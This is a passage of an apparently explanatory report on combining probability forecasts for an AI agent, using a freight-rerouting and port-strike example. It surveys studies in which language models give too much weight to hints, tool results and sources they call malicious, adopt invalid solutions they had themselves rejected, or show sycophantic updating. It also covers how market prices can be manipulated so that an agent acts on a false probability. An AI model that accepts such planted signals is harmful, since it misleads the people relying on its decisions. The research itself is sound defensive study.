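The linear pool also keeps the probabilities of mutually exclusive events adding up to 100%, which averaging log-odds does not. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging log-odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. If the events were a strike in June, a strike in July and no strike, the agent could rescale the three probabilities to a third each. But the chance of a strike would then be 66.7% if the agent added the probabilities for the two months, and 67.5% if it pooled the experts' probabilities of a strike in either month.

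The logarithmic pool has the advantage of giving the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after averaging. Suppose news of the picket marshals doubles each of the three sources' odds of a strike. Averaging log-odds then gives 81% in either order. With the linear pool, updating first gives 77% and averaging first gives 79%.

The logarithmic pool also gives more influence to forecasts near 0 or 1. If one source forecasts 1% and another 50%, the linear pool gives 25.5% and the logarithmic pool 9%. The lower figure makes sense if the first source is calibrated, because a calibrated forecast of 1% requires strong evidence. If that source is overconfident, it pulls the pooled forecast too far toward 0. A single forecast of 0% makes the result 0%. The median, which is 70% for the port strike, is less sensitive to one extreme forecast, including a planted one.

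### When to push the average outward

Averages of human forecasts are often too close to 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, correct this by moving the average away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. Their formula turns a probability p into pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), which multiplies its log-odds by a. If a is 2.5, an average of 70% becomes 89%.

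One reason averaged probabilities can end up too close to 50% is that probabilities can't go above 100% or below 0%. Suppose the right answer is 99%, and two forecasters make equal and opposite errors of 2 in log-odds. They report 99.9% and 93%, which average 96%. Taking the median of a large group or averaging log-odds avoids this problem.

The other reason, which affects all three methods, is that a forecaster who knows she is missing information will sensibly stay closer to 50%. If many forecasters say 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all of those reasons could be much more confident. But Baron and colleagues also found cases where the best a was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme.

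*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a formula with one adjustable number on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, and the formula outperformed several widely used ways of combining forecasts. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) showed that the right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average forecast of a team that works closely together needs little extremizing, while the average of forecasts from very different sources needs a lot.

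*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that the adjustment should, more precisely, move the pooled estimate away from the prior probability, which for the strike is the 30% base rate. If the pooled estimate were 40%, doubling its log-odds would lower it to 31%, but doubling its distance from the base rate in log-odds would raise it to 51%, just enough to justify rerouting at the original price.

This suggests a general formula for N sources:

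pooled log-odds = base rate + d × (average − base rate)

All terms are in log-odds. Setting d to 1 gives the logarithmic pool, and setting it to N gives the sum for separate evidence. For calibrated, equally informative sources whose log-odds follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives d = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two sources' log-odds among disputes that end the same way.

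| Correlation ρ | Multiplier d | Chance of a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 85% |
| 0 | 3 | 98% |

If rerouting costs $160,000, the agent should stay on course in the first two rows and reroute in the others. These percentages are only a guide, because the three sources are unlikely to be equally informative, but they show how quickly overlap reduces the combined estimate.

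### Had the second model read the market?

A single correlation doesn't adequately describe sources that have drawn on one another, so the agent needs to know what went into each number. The next table assumes that the agent's news and the traders' evidence are separate, and that the second model used its information correctly, except in the last row.

| What the second model's 85% is based on | Chance of a strike |
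|---|---|
| Only evidence that the agent and traders lack | 98% |
| The market price, plus new evidence | 90% |
| The market price, the agent's news, plus new evidence | 85% |
| The market price, plus an adjustment that means nothing | 78% |

In the second row, the model's 85% already includes the market's 70%, so the agent should combine the 85% with its own 40% and leave the market out. If it counts the market again, it will put the chance of a peaceful settlement at 2% instead of 10%. Double counting can also happen with one source, but it is harder to notice here because the market's evidence is repeated under the model's name.

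The agent needs to know the base rate each source started from, the evidence it used, and when it made its forecast. A model's search log may show whether it opened the exchange's website. If the agent can't tell, it can use settled questions to measure how much the model's forecast usually improves accuracy when combined with the market's.

### How a worse forecast can improve a better one

Tiwari and colleagues measured this on 4,974 settled yes-or-no questions. The outside forecasts came from Polymarket, the play-money exchange Manifold, forecasting crowds and statistical models. Four open language models made their own forecasts without web search or access to the outside forecast.

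The best model's Brier score was 0.0946, 24.94% worse than the outside forecast's score of 0.0757 after recalibration. Yet a pool of the outside forecast and all four models scored 0.0732, 3.35% better than the outside forecast alone (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%).

To see how this is possible, let g be the outside forecast, f the model's forecast and y the outcome. The pool moves a fraction λ of the way from g to f. Write D for the disagreement f − g and e for the outside forecast's error g − y. With E standing for an average over questions, the pool's Brier score is:

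E[(e + λD)²] = E[e²] + 2λE[De] + λ²E[D²]

Let D be a model's forecast minus the outside forecast, and let e be the outside forecast minus the outcome. Adding λD to the outside forecast gives a combined forecast, whose expected squared error is lowest when λ = −E[De]/E[D²]. This λ reduces the outside forecast's expected squared error by E[De]²/E[D²], which Tiwari and colleagues call the model's combination value. This value is positive whenever the model's disagreement helps predict the outside forecast's errors. The model is less accurate than the outside forecast whenever the best λ is below one half, but it can still improve the outside forecast when the two are combined.

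Suppose a market gives each of 100 port disputes a 70% chance of ending in a strike. A model gives 90% for half of them, of which 37 end in strikes, and 50% for the other half, of which 33 do. The model's Brier score is worse than the market's (0.234 against 0.210), but the model correctly identifies the riskier half and only exaggerates the difference. The best λ, the weight on the model, is 0.2, which gives forecasts of 74% and 66% and a Brier score of 0.208.

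Tiwari and colleagues' pool gives each outside source its own weights, shrunk toward a common set. With only the common set, the improvement was 1.91%. More flexible machine-learning methods reached up to 3.57%, but the difference from the simpler pool could have been due to chance.

Showing the models the outside forecast first more than halved the value of combining their forecasts with it, even though their own forecasts became more accurate (their average Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098). Their typical disagreement with the outside forecast shrank from 12.6 to 7.2 percentage points. The agent should therefore ask the second model for its forecast before mentioning the market price.

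The models also added less where more people had taken part. Their combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the least participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. If these weights applied to the port strike, the second model's 85% would raise the market's 70% to 73% in a thin market and barely change it in a busy one. Treating the two as separate evidence would give 97%.

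The models were small by current standards. They made their forecasts after the events, although the questions were dated after the models' training data ended. The gain was about the same size on a separate set of 1,173 later questions, but that set was too small to rule out zero gain.

### Mixing stronger systems with the market

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger system that searches the news and combines ten runs. The paper fitted the mix of market price and model forecast that gave the lowest Brier score on two sets of questions. *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 856 Kalshi contracts about whether a company would say a particular word on its earnings call.

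| Questions | Market's score | Model's score | Mix's score | Model's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 market questions from ForecastBench | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 87% |
| 1,610 questions from heavily traded contracts | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 | 33% |
| 856 earnings-call contracts | 0.140 | 0.147 | 0.139 | 30% |

On the ForecastBench questions, combining the market's forecast with the model's did no better than the model alone. This is weak evidence against using the market, because the model had probably already seen the market price. Its score of 0.075 matches the score it got when the researchers gave it the price, and it scored 0.085 without the price. The sample is also so small that the confidence interval for the model's weight runs from 42% to 100%.

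The second row is better evidence that a model can improve on a strong market's forecast. The system was less accurate than the market price, but it still received a third of the weight in the combined forecast, which was more accurate than either alone. That weight would move the port-strike estimate from 70% to 75%.

The gain on earnings calls was only 0.001, and Kim and colleagues give no margin of error for it. Their model had seen the market price and revised it using news and the previous call's transcript, so giving the model a weight of 30% means accepting 30% of its revision. When the model and the market were on opposite sides of 50%, the model did better in 22 of 38 cases with prices between 50% and 70%, but in only 6 of 32 cases at other prices.

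Alur and colleagues also compared ways of combining runs of their own system. On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single run scored 0.118 and the average of ten scored 0.114 (lower is better). Having a language model read all ten and choose a number gave 0.117, because it gave outliers too much weight. Having it look for disagreements among the runs and search for facts to resolve them gave 0.1125. Multiplying the log-odds by √3, or about 1.73, then improved the score to 0.108. Alur and colleagues attribute this last gain to language models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%. Separate evidence is not the main reason, since every run uses the same model.

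### When models make the same mistakes

Asking more models helps less than it seems to, because they tend to be wrong about the same questions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, traded on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between any two copies' errors was 0.70. The formula N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation, makes the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone.

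Adding more copies of the same model has a limited benefit because their errors are correlated. As the number of copies grows, the effective number of independent forecasters approaches 1/ρ, which is 1.43 at a correlation of 0.70. Markets of 40 copies were no more accurate than markets of five. Between models from different developers, the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy.

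Begin and colleagues trace much of the problem to the stage of training that rewards preferred answers. In one family of open models, that stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at eight billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so these figures may exaggerate how often models fail together on ordinary forecasts. Still, if the agent and the second model share an underlying model, the agent should treat their agreement as weak evidence. The market may share some of their errors too, since language models now trade on Kalshi and Polymarket.

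In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) studied forecasts that 15 models made without web search on 254 Manifold questions. On the 94 questions settled after every model's training data ended, the plain average scored 0.313, worse than always answering 50%. Averaging log-odds did worse still. A logistic regression with weights learned from the earlier questions scored 0.241.

The size of a model's learned weight had almost no relation to its accuracy (rank correlation −0.08) and was more closely related to how independent its errors were (0.48). Nine of the 15 weights were negative, which can make sense if two models share a bias, because subtracting some of one forecast cancels part of the other's error. Methods such as Hedge can't produce such combinations because they set weights only by each source's own record. But the combined forecast's Brier score of 0.241 is only slightly better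 than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, so much of the gain may have come from moving overconfident forecasts closer to 50%.

Douven's results are also a reason not to set weights using old questions whose answers the models may have memorised. On the original 208 questions, the average of five small models had a Brier score 36% higher (worse) than the average of ten large commercial models. On the 94 later questions, it was 9% higher.

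### Letting sources set their own weights

A source may know better than the agent which questions it can answer well. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) have each model report a probability and a wager, and use the wagers as weights in the pool. Once the outcome is known, a model that wagered w receives:

payout = w × (its score − the others' score − c × w)

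Here a higher score is better, the others' score is a benchmark computed from the rest of the pool, and c is a constant that penalizes large wagers. Because the benchmark doesn't depend on the model's own forecast, the model maximizes its expected payout by reporting its actual probability estimate, whatever the others do. Its best wager is its expected advantage over the benchmark divided by 2c, or zero if that advantage is negative.

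Suppose c is 0.1 and the second model's estimated advantage over the benchmark is 0.04. Its best wager is 0.2, for an expected payout of 0.004. Wagering 0.4 would give it more influence but reduce its expected payout to zero. A source with an estimated advantage of 0.02 would wager 0.1 and get half the weight of a 0.2 wager.

Luo and colleagues tested four models of seven to nine billion parameters, training a small network for each model to choose its wagers. The pooled predictions were about as good as those from methods that learn weights centrally with access to every model's internal state. Most of the tests used multiple-choice questions, and the forecasting test was synthetic.

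The payouts have to matter to the source or its operator, and the organiser can lose money, though Luo and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. An overconfident model will also wager too much until enough outcomes have corrected it. More fundamentally, the wagers measure how much better a model is than the others, rather than how much it would improve the pool. Models like those Tiwari and colleagues tested would wager nothing on questions where they expected to do worse than the outside forecast, even if their disagreement with it would have improved the pool.

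## How do language models weigh outside signals in practice?

An agent that looks up a market price often adds it to its prompt and leaves the weighing to its language model. To measure how the model weighs such a signal, researchers ask it a question with and without the signal, then compare the change in its answer with the change that Bayes' rule requires. Most of these experiments use quiz or arithmetic questions, because researchers can control the signal exactly and don't have to wait for a forecasting question to resolve.

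### A hint from a dog

Guo and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to three small reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering. The models were versions of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and SmolLM3 with two to four billion parameters. Some prompts included the sentence "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", and others credited the same hint to "my friend" or "my dog". For each model, they chose 800 pairs of a question and a suggested answer, which could be right or wrong. They ran each prompt 200 or 500 times to estimate how often the model would give the suggested answer.

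A hint added roughly the same amount to the suggested answer's log-odds whether the model had been giving that answer 10% or 90% of the time. In Qwen, the dog's hint added 2.40 on average and the professor's added 3.86. The friend's hint had about as much influence as the dog's. An answer that Qwen would otherwise give 25% of the time therefore rises to about 79% with the dog's hint and 94% with the professor's.

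Bayes' rule also adds a fixed amount for a given source, so adding a fixed amount is right, but this amount is too large. On a question with four possible answers, adding 2.40 is correct for a source that is right 79% of the time, which is too high an accuracy to assume for a dog.

The researchers then told Qwen and Gemma that a predictor was right a stated percentage of the time and otherwise picked one of the three wrong answers at random. The table shows the average shift in log-odds and, in brackets, the accuracy that would have justified a shift of that size.

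| Declared accuracy | Correct shift | Gemma's shift | Qwen's shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +1.72 (65%) | +2.00 (71%) |
| 25% | 0 | +1.59 (62%) | +2.70 (83%) |
| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 (63%) | +2.89 (86%) |
| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 (64%) | +3.30 (90%) |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 (69%) | +3.99 (95%) |

Gemma responded to every predictor in the table as if it were right about two thirds of the time, so it gave unreliable predictors too much weight and reliable ones too little. Qwen's response was about right for a predictor with 95% accuracy and too strong for all the others.

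The models could move away from an answer when the prompt told them to. When the professor hinted that the answer was *not* X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. A predictor that is always wrong also rules out X by naming it, but its hints moved both models toward X. The models apparently had trouble turning an accuracy figure into evidence. An agent may therefore do better to correct a probability first and put only the corrected number in the prompt, rather than the raw number with a note about its source.

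Warnings reduced the effect without removing it. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds by 0.44 in both models, enough to move a probability from 25% to 34%. When the hint came in an excerpt from a web page, an instruction not to rely on the excerpt reduced the shift by 1.0 to 2.0 but still left a shift of 1.0 to 2.1.

Models do give more weight to more credible sources. The professor had more influence than the dog, and *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that a false claim changed models' answers far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when the user simply believed it. Guo and colleagues used small models because they needed hundreds of runs per prompt, and they leave open whether much larger models respond the same way.

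### How much of its own estimate a model keeps

Kawada and Kellis tested larger models, though on similar kinds of question. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve open models with three to 70 billion parameters. Before showing a model a suggested answer, they measured the probability it already gave to that answer and to the correct one. They then fitted this relationship, where the log-odds compare the suggested answer with the correct one:

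log-odds after = w × log-odds before + effect of the suggestion

A Bayesian gives its prior a weight w of 1, because a suggestion doesn't weaken the evidence that came before it. In the nine models tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. Receiving a suggestion therefore reduced the weight on a model's prior view, in addition to whatever influence the suggestion itself had.

If forecasts work the same way, this could change the freight decision. Suppose the agent has strong evidence against a strike and estimates 5%, while the market has independent evidence that multiplies the odds by 5.44, as before. The correct combined estimate is 22%, and the cargo should stay on course. With a prior weight of 0.4, the agent's 5% first rises to 24%, and the market's evidence then raises it to 63%, so the agent reroutes.

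Guo and colleagues' results conflict with this. A constant shift corresponds to a prior weight of 1, and their estimates of that weight range from 0.92 to 1.09. The results may differ because Guo and colleagues' models reasoned at length before answering, while Kawada and Kellis measured probabilities just before the model wrote its answer. The models and tasks also differed, so neither study shows which difference matters.

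The prior weight also depended on how the suggestion arrived. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 when a user stated the answer, but from 0.00 to 0.44 when a tool returned it. Gemma 4 E4B gave its own view no weight when a tool disagreed with it. The tool results are more relevant to agents that use market prices, since they usually get those prices through a tool. When the suggestion came from a user, models adopted a wrong answer more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of 18 percentage points.

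Models were also more likely to accept wrong answers that they already tended to give. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time, compared with 6% for other wrong answers about as far from the truth. Relying on advice from a second model in the same family is therefore risky, because it tends to suggest the errors that the first model is most likely to accept.

### When the same advice helps one model and harms another

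The same kind of wrong suggestion can help a weak model but harm a strong one. On problems that models almost never solved alone, showing them a wrong number close to the correct answer raised the share of correct answers from 0.4% to 16%, presumably because it gave them a useful starting point. On problems that they usually solved, this kind of suggestion cut the share from 76% to 22% in one group and from 100% to 41% in another.

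Kawada and Kellis use these shares to calculate how reliable a source must be before it is worth consulting. Let G be the model's accuracy alone, C its accuracy after a correct suggestion and W its accuracy after a wrong one. A source that is right with probability r gives an average accuracy of rC + (1 − r)W, which is better than G if:

r > (G − W)/(C − W)

Suppose a model's accuracy is 76% with no suggestion, 98% with a correct suggestion and 22% with a near miss. The source then has to be right more than 71% of the time to improve the model's accuracy. The weakest models are more accurate with a near miss than with no suggestion, so even a source that gives only near misses improves their answers.

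Good's theorem shows that a Bayesian who knew the source's reliability would never expect to do worse by consulting it. These models could do worse because they gave wrong suggestions too much weight. In eight of the nine models, near misses began to do harm once the model could solve a certain share of comparable problems alone, ranging from 16% to 47% depending on the model.

Kawada and Kellis compared simple policies for using a source that is right 80% of the time. Relative to consulting the source only when it helps, always consulting it lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points, while never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points. Those figures assume that the source's errors are near misses and that easy and hard problems are equally common.

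### Catching an error and using it anyway

One obvious safeguard is to have the model check a signal before using it. Kawada and Kellis tested whether the ability to check an answer affects its use by turning each problem into three separate tasks:

1. **Generate:** the model solves the problem alone.
2. **Check:** the model sees a proposed answer and judges whether it is right.
3. **Use:** the model solves the problem with the same proposed answer in its prompt, as a tool result or a user's remark.

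Each task has its own prompt, so the model can't see its verdict from the second task when it does the third.

The clearest results came from logic puzzles in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. In the second task, when the models had room to write out their working, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of invalid solutions. In the third task, all twelve adopted between 93% and 100% of the invalid solutions they had rejected in the second, with Qwen3-32B adopting 100% after rejecting every one.

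The rejection rates may overstate the models' ability to check solutions, because that test contained only invalid solutions and a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. On a separate test of individual conditions, which also included valid cases, eleven models had a balanced accuracy of 67% to 100%. Most could therefore check at least partly, but this ability had almost no effect on their answers.

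Kawada and Kellis found the same separation inside the networks. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, they could tell from the internal state whether a wrong sum had the right last digit. Altering that part of the state changed Gemma's answers but not Llama's. Llama's explanations were a poor guide to its decisions. Before answering, it called the suggested number correct in 58 of 60 cases. After the researchers altered its internal state so that it gave a different answer, it called the same number incorrect in all 60.

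More reasoning might narrow the gap. On physics and biology problems, ten of the twelve models wrote a median of at most 33 tokens (word fragments) of working, out of the 4,096 allowed. Gemma 4 31B, which wrote more, adopted 45% of wrong suggestions in the third of cases where it wrote the least and 21% in the third where it wrote the most. The cases may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the improvement.

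Stronger models have a similar weakness. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and four other models on workplace chats in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. In one scenario, an analyst disagreed with the others about customer retention and reported a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 customers. A sample of that size gives an interval about 3.5 percentage points wide, so the analyst's was almost 60 times too narrow.

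When the models reviewed this claim on its own, all six identified the problem at least 95% of the time. When they had to produce an estimate from the whole chat, they mostly ignored it. Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence as:

influence = (model's estimate − others' average)/(analyst's estimate − others' average)

An influence of 0 means the model follows the other sources, and 1 means it follows the lone dissenting analyst. Across three scenarios, Opus gave the analyst an influence of 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. If the others average 82% and the analyst says 49%, an influence of 0.67 gives an estimate of 60%. Averaged over all six models, impossible statistics increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did.

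Sometimes a model noticed the problem while writing its estimate but continued anyway. Opus questioned the impossible interval in 15% of the retention chats, and in 65% of those chats it still endorsed the analyst. Other flaws were hard to spot even in isolation. At most 23% of reviews identified a reported p-value smaller than the experiment could have produced.

Asking the models to think critically made no meaningful difference. Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist that named the exact statistical tests to apply, and concluded that it made models sceptical of good and bad statistics alike. However, their figures show that the strongest models did distinguish between the two, but only when the checklist told them what to look for. With the checklist, the dissenter's influence on GPT-5.4 fell from 0.48 to 0.26 when the statistics were impossible, but only from 0.58 to 0.54 when they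 were valid. For Opus, it fell from 0.67 to 0.28 with impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 with valid ones. For the two open models, the checklist increased the influence of both kinds of statistics.

An agent could run the check as a separate step and remove any signal that fails it, so that a bad number never reaches the prompt for the final estimate. But in the isolated reviews, all six models also found something to criticise in every valid claim, so the agent would need to act only on specific errors it can confirm, such as an interval too narrow for its sample.

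### Stubborn and suggestible at once

The experiments so far mostly show models giving outside signals too much weight. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that the same model can give these signals too much or too little weight, depending on whether it can see its own earlier answer.

Researchers asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city and recorded its confidence. They then showed it advice attributed to a fictional model, whose stated accuracy varied from 50% to 100%. Inventing the advice let them control whether it agreed with Gemma's first answer. The prompt showed that answer in half of the versions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

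When its first answer was hidden, Gemma changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayesian updating would after opposing advice, and about 1.1 times as much after supporting advice. After opposing advice, Gemma also ended up 30 percentage points less confident in its first answer than it should have been, so the larger ratio isn't just the result of a small correct change.

The next table shows how easily Gemma switched away from a hidden answer. A Bayesian should switch only if her confidence in her answer is below the adviser's accuracy.

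| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which a Bayesian switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In the first row, the adviser does no better than a coin toss, so a Bayesian would ignore it. According to the prompt, the adviser had trained on the same data as Gemma. This makes agreement weaker evidence than the Bayesian benchmark assumes, but it can't justify switching answers because an adviser with chance accuracy disagrees.

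Gemma switched answers after opposing advice only 39% of the time when its first answer was visible, compared with 85% when it was hidden. Showing Gemma its first answer made its confidence in that answer 21 points too high even without advice. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that, with this boost removed, Gemma still gave opposing advice twice its proper weight. The boost had a larger effect than this overweighting, so Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was about nine points too high after opposing advice.

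In the freight example, an agent whose prompt includes "my estimate is 40%" might therefore adjust too little when it sees the market's 70%, while one that lost its notes might adjust too much. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, also stuck to visible answers, and GPT-4o gave opposing advice too much weight. DeepSeek 7B didn't follow the advice at all. All of these models are old, and a two-way choice about latitudes is very different from a forecast based on several documents.

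Kawada and Kellis showed models two different messages that proposed the same answer. The combined effect was smaller than the sum of the messages' separate effects, and the shortfall was 39% to 71% of the first message's effect alone. If the messages come from independent sources, a Bayesian would count both in full. The models were closer to correct when a tool repeated the same message, since they mostly discounted the repeat. When two messages differed in strength, the later one had more influence.

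Other work also suggests that models give recent evidence too much weight. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested reasoning models that chose experiments in batches and learned from the results. A Bayesian can't predict from her current beliefs whether new data will raise or lower her estimate. The models' high estimates regularly fell and their low ones regularly rose by more than they should have, which indicates overreaction. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models updated in a roughly Bayesian way early in a game but less so as it went on. An agent that checks a market every hour for weeks might have both problems.

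### Models shown a market price

Yang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about forecasts with their Prophet Arena benchmark, which normally gives models both market prices and news articles. On a sample of 100 events, they also removed the prices, the articles or both. Forecasts made from prices alone were on average only slightly less accurate than those made from both, though their quality varied more. Forecasts made with neither were the worst.

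The models mostly followed the market price but avoided extreme probabilities. When the price was close to 100%, Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability that high. GPT-5 and Grok 4 also gave less extreme probabilities than the market but stayed closer to the price. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes went slightly above the price when it was between 50% and 60%.

This comparison includes only contracts that settled as "yes", so it can't show whether the models would also have given higher probabilities than the market to events priced near zero. A model that pulls every price toward 50% would look much the same in this comparison as one that lowers high prices.

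Caution of this kind should usually make forecasts worse, because market prices on topics other than weather already tend to be slightly too close to 50%. The scores across the whole benchmark don't show this effect. GPT-5's stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 4.2 percentage points on average, compared with 6.9 for the market. Their Brier scores were almost the same, at 0.184 and 0.187. About three quarters of the events were in sport, so these scores are weak evidence of how models treat a price in a labour dispute.

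Tiwari and colleagues found that models add less to an outside forecast once they have seen it, so a model that follows the market price closely isn't necessarily weighing it well. Instructions can help. Kim and colleagues got better-calibrated forecasts on earnings calls by telling their model to start from the market price instead of estimating the probability from scratch.

### Do current models discount unreliable inputs?

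The most detailed measurements come from models much weaker than those now available. Guo and colleagues' largest model has about three billion parameters, Kumaran and colleagues relied mainly on one with twelve billion, and most of Kawada and Kellis's models did little reasoning. Size alone doesn't determine how a model uses evidence. On word problems, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 adopted a suggested answer in about 45% of trials, while Llama 3.3, at the same size, did so in about 33%. Llama 3.3 still adopted virtually every invalid solution to the logic puzzles.

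*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared models from several families and release years and found that, without reasoning, they did not update accurately by Bayes' rule. Stronger models gave mostly consistent probabilities within one conversation, but their answers about related events in separate conversations often contradicted each other. An agent that starts a new conversation with its model for each signal could therefore get contradictory probabilities.

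*Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on investment advice. Each client's profile contained an answer to a question about attitude to risk. Such answers are noisy because the same person may answer differently on another day. The experiment measured how strongly a model's recommended share of stocks depended on the answer, with and without a note saying that the answer was highly reliable.

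According to classical test theory, a standard method for handling noisy questionnaires, the models without the note should have relied on the answer only about a third as much. Five models kept 96% to 100% of their response, Claude Haiku 5.5 kept 89%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept 77%. So by default, even recent models treated a noisy input as almost exact.

They did respond to a note with the opposite message, so they can take reliability into account when the prompt mentions it. This is better than Gemma, which barely responded to declared accuracy, but it doesn't show that they discount by the right amount. For the port strike, an agent that knows its market's calibration slope is 0.85 would be safer calculating the corrected 67% itself than giving its model the 70% and a note that the exchange is a little overconfident.

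## How are signals manipulated, and how can an agent notice?

Someone who wants an agent to act on a false probability can trade to move a market's price, plant news for traders to react to, tamper with how the contract settles, or edit the text where the agent reads the number. They may want something other than a trading profit. Fortune (2026) describes fears that wealthy partisans will bid up a candidate's odds to discourage the other side's voters, and that candidates will use good odds to raise money. In the freight example, the firm that would earn $100,000 for rerouting the cargo has a reason to make a strike look likely.

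### Moving the price

In theory, manipulating a price gives other traders a financial reason to correct it. If the right price is 40 cents and someone buys until it reaches 70, anyone who knows the right price can sell at a profit. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) describes a 2009 model by Hanson and Oprea in which the chance to profit attracts informed traders, so a manipulator can make the price more accurate. In a 2006 laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, some traders earned a bonus for pushing the median price up. The other traders knew which way they were pushing and allowed for it, and the price stayed accurate.

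Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, got a different result on Manifold, where traders could at the time convert their play money into charitable donations. They randomly assigned 817 markets to have the price raised by five percentage points, lowered by five, or left alone. Each trade cost them about $2 at most. If other traders had fully corrected the prices, the ten-point gap between the raised and lowered groups would have closed.

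| Time after the trade | Gap between the groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Traders undid the push faster in busier markets. After a week, they had undone 33% of it in markets with an above-median number of traders and 17% in the rest. They had undone 47% when the same question was also on Metaculus and 23% when it wasn't, although that difference could be due to chance.

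In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, the effect of manipulation on the price lasts because some traders treat the price as information and move their beliefs toward it. If every trader adopts the price as their belief, the price never returns to its earlier level. AI agents that defer to a market and then trade in it would therefore make the effects of manipulation last longer.

In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices by four points in 110 real-money markets, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap shrank faster but was still there on all six days for which they had data from every market. They suspect that a much larger push would look implausible and fade sooner, and that repeated small trades would work better than the single trade they used.

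The manipulators in the early laboratory studies lost their own money when they traded badly. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, removed that restraint. Eight traders each received a private hint that was right two thirds of the time. In most rounds they faced a manipulator who knew the answer, held a third of the cash and earned money only when onlookers bet on the wrong outcome. In the session without manipulators, the average price had a correlation of 0.69 with the probability implied by all the hints together. With manipulators, it was 0.02.

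Each of those figures comes from one session of 20 rounds, and the design deliberately favoured the manipulators. Deck and colleagues also found that the manipulators mainly affected completed trades, while offers still waiting for a buyer or seller remained informative, so an agent can look at those offers as well as the last price. But posting and cancelling an offer costs little, so a manipulator who expected this could fake offers too.

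Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated a market with 100 ordinary traders and one very large one. The large trader needed about 40% of the market's money to cause a meaningful error, which sounds reassuring. However, that trader overvalued the contract by only ten points. Smart and colleagues also derive a formula for the lasting error:

price error = large trader's share of the money × (large trader's valuation − right probability)

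A trader who has 40% of the money and overvalues the contract by ten points moves the price four points too high. A trader who doesn't mind losing money can trade as if a strike were certain. If the right probability is 40%, that trader needs only a sixth of the money to hold the price at 50%, and half of it to hold the price at 70%. The formula assumes that the other traders are right on average and don't follow the price. In the simulations, well-informed traders earned more when the large trader was present, as Hanson and Oprea's argument requires, but prices recovered more slowly when the other traders copied the price heavily.

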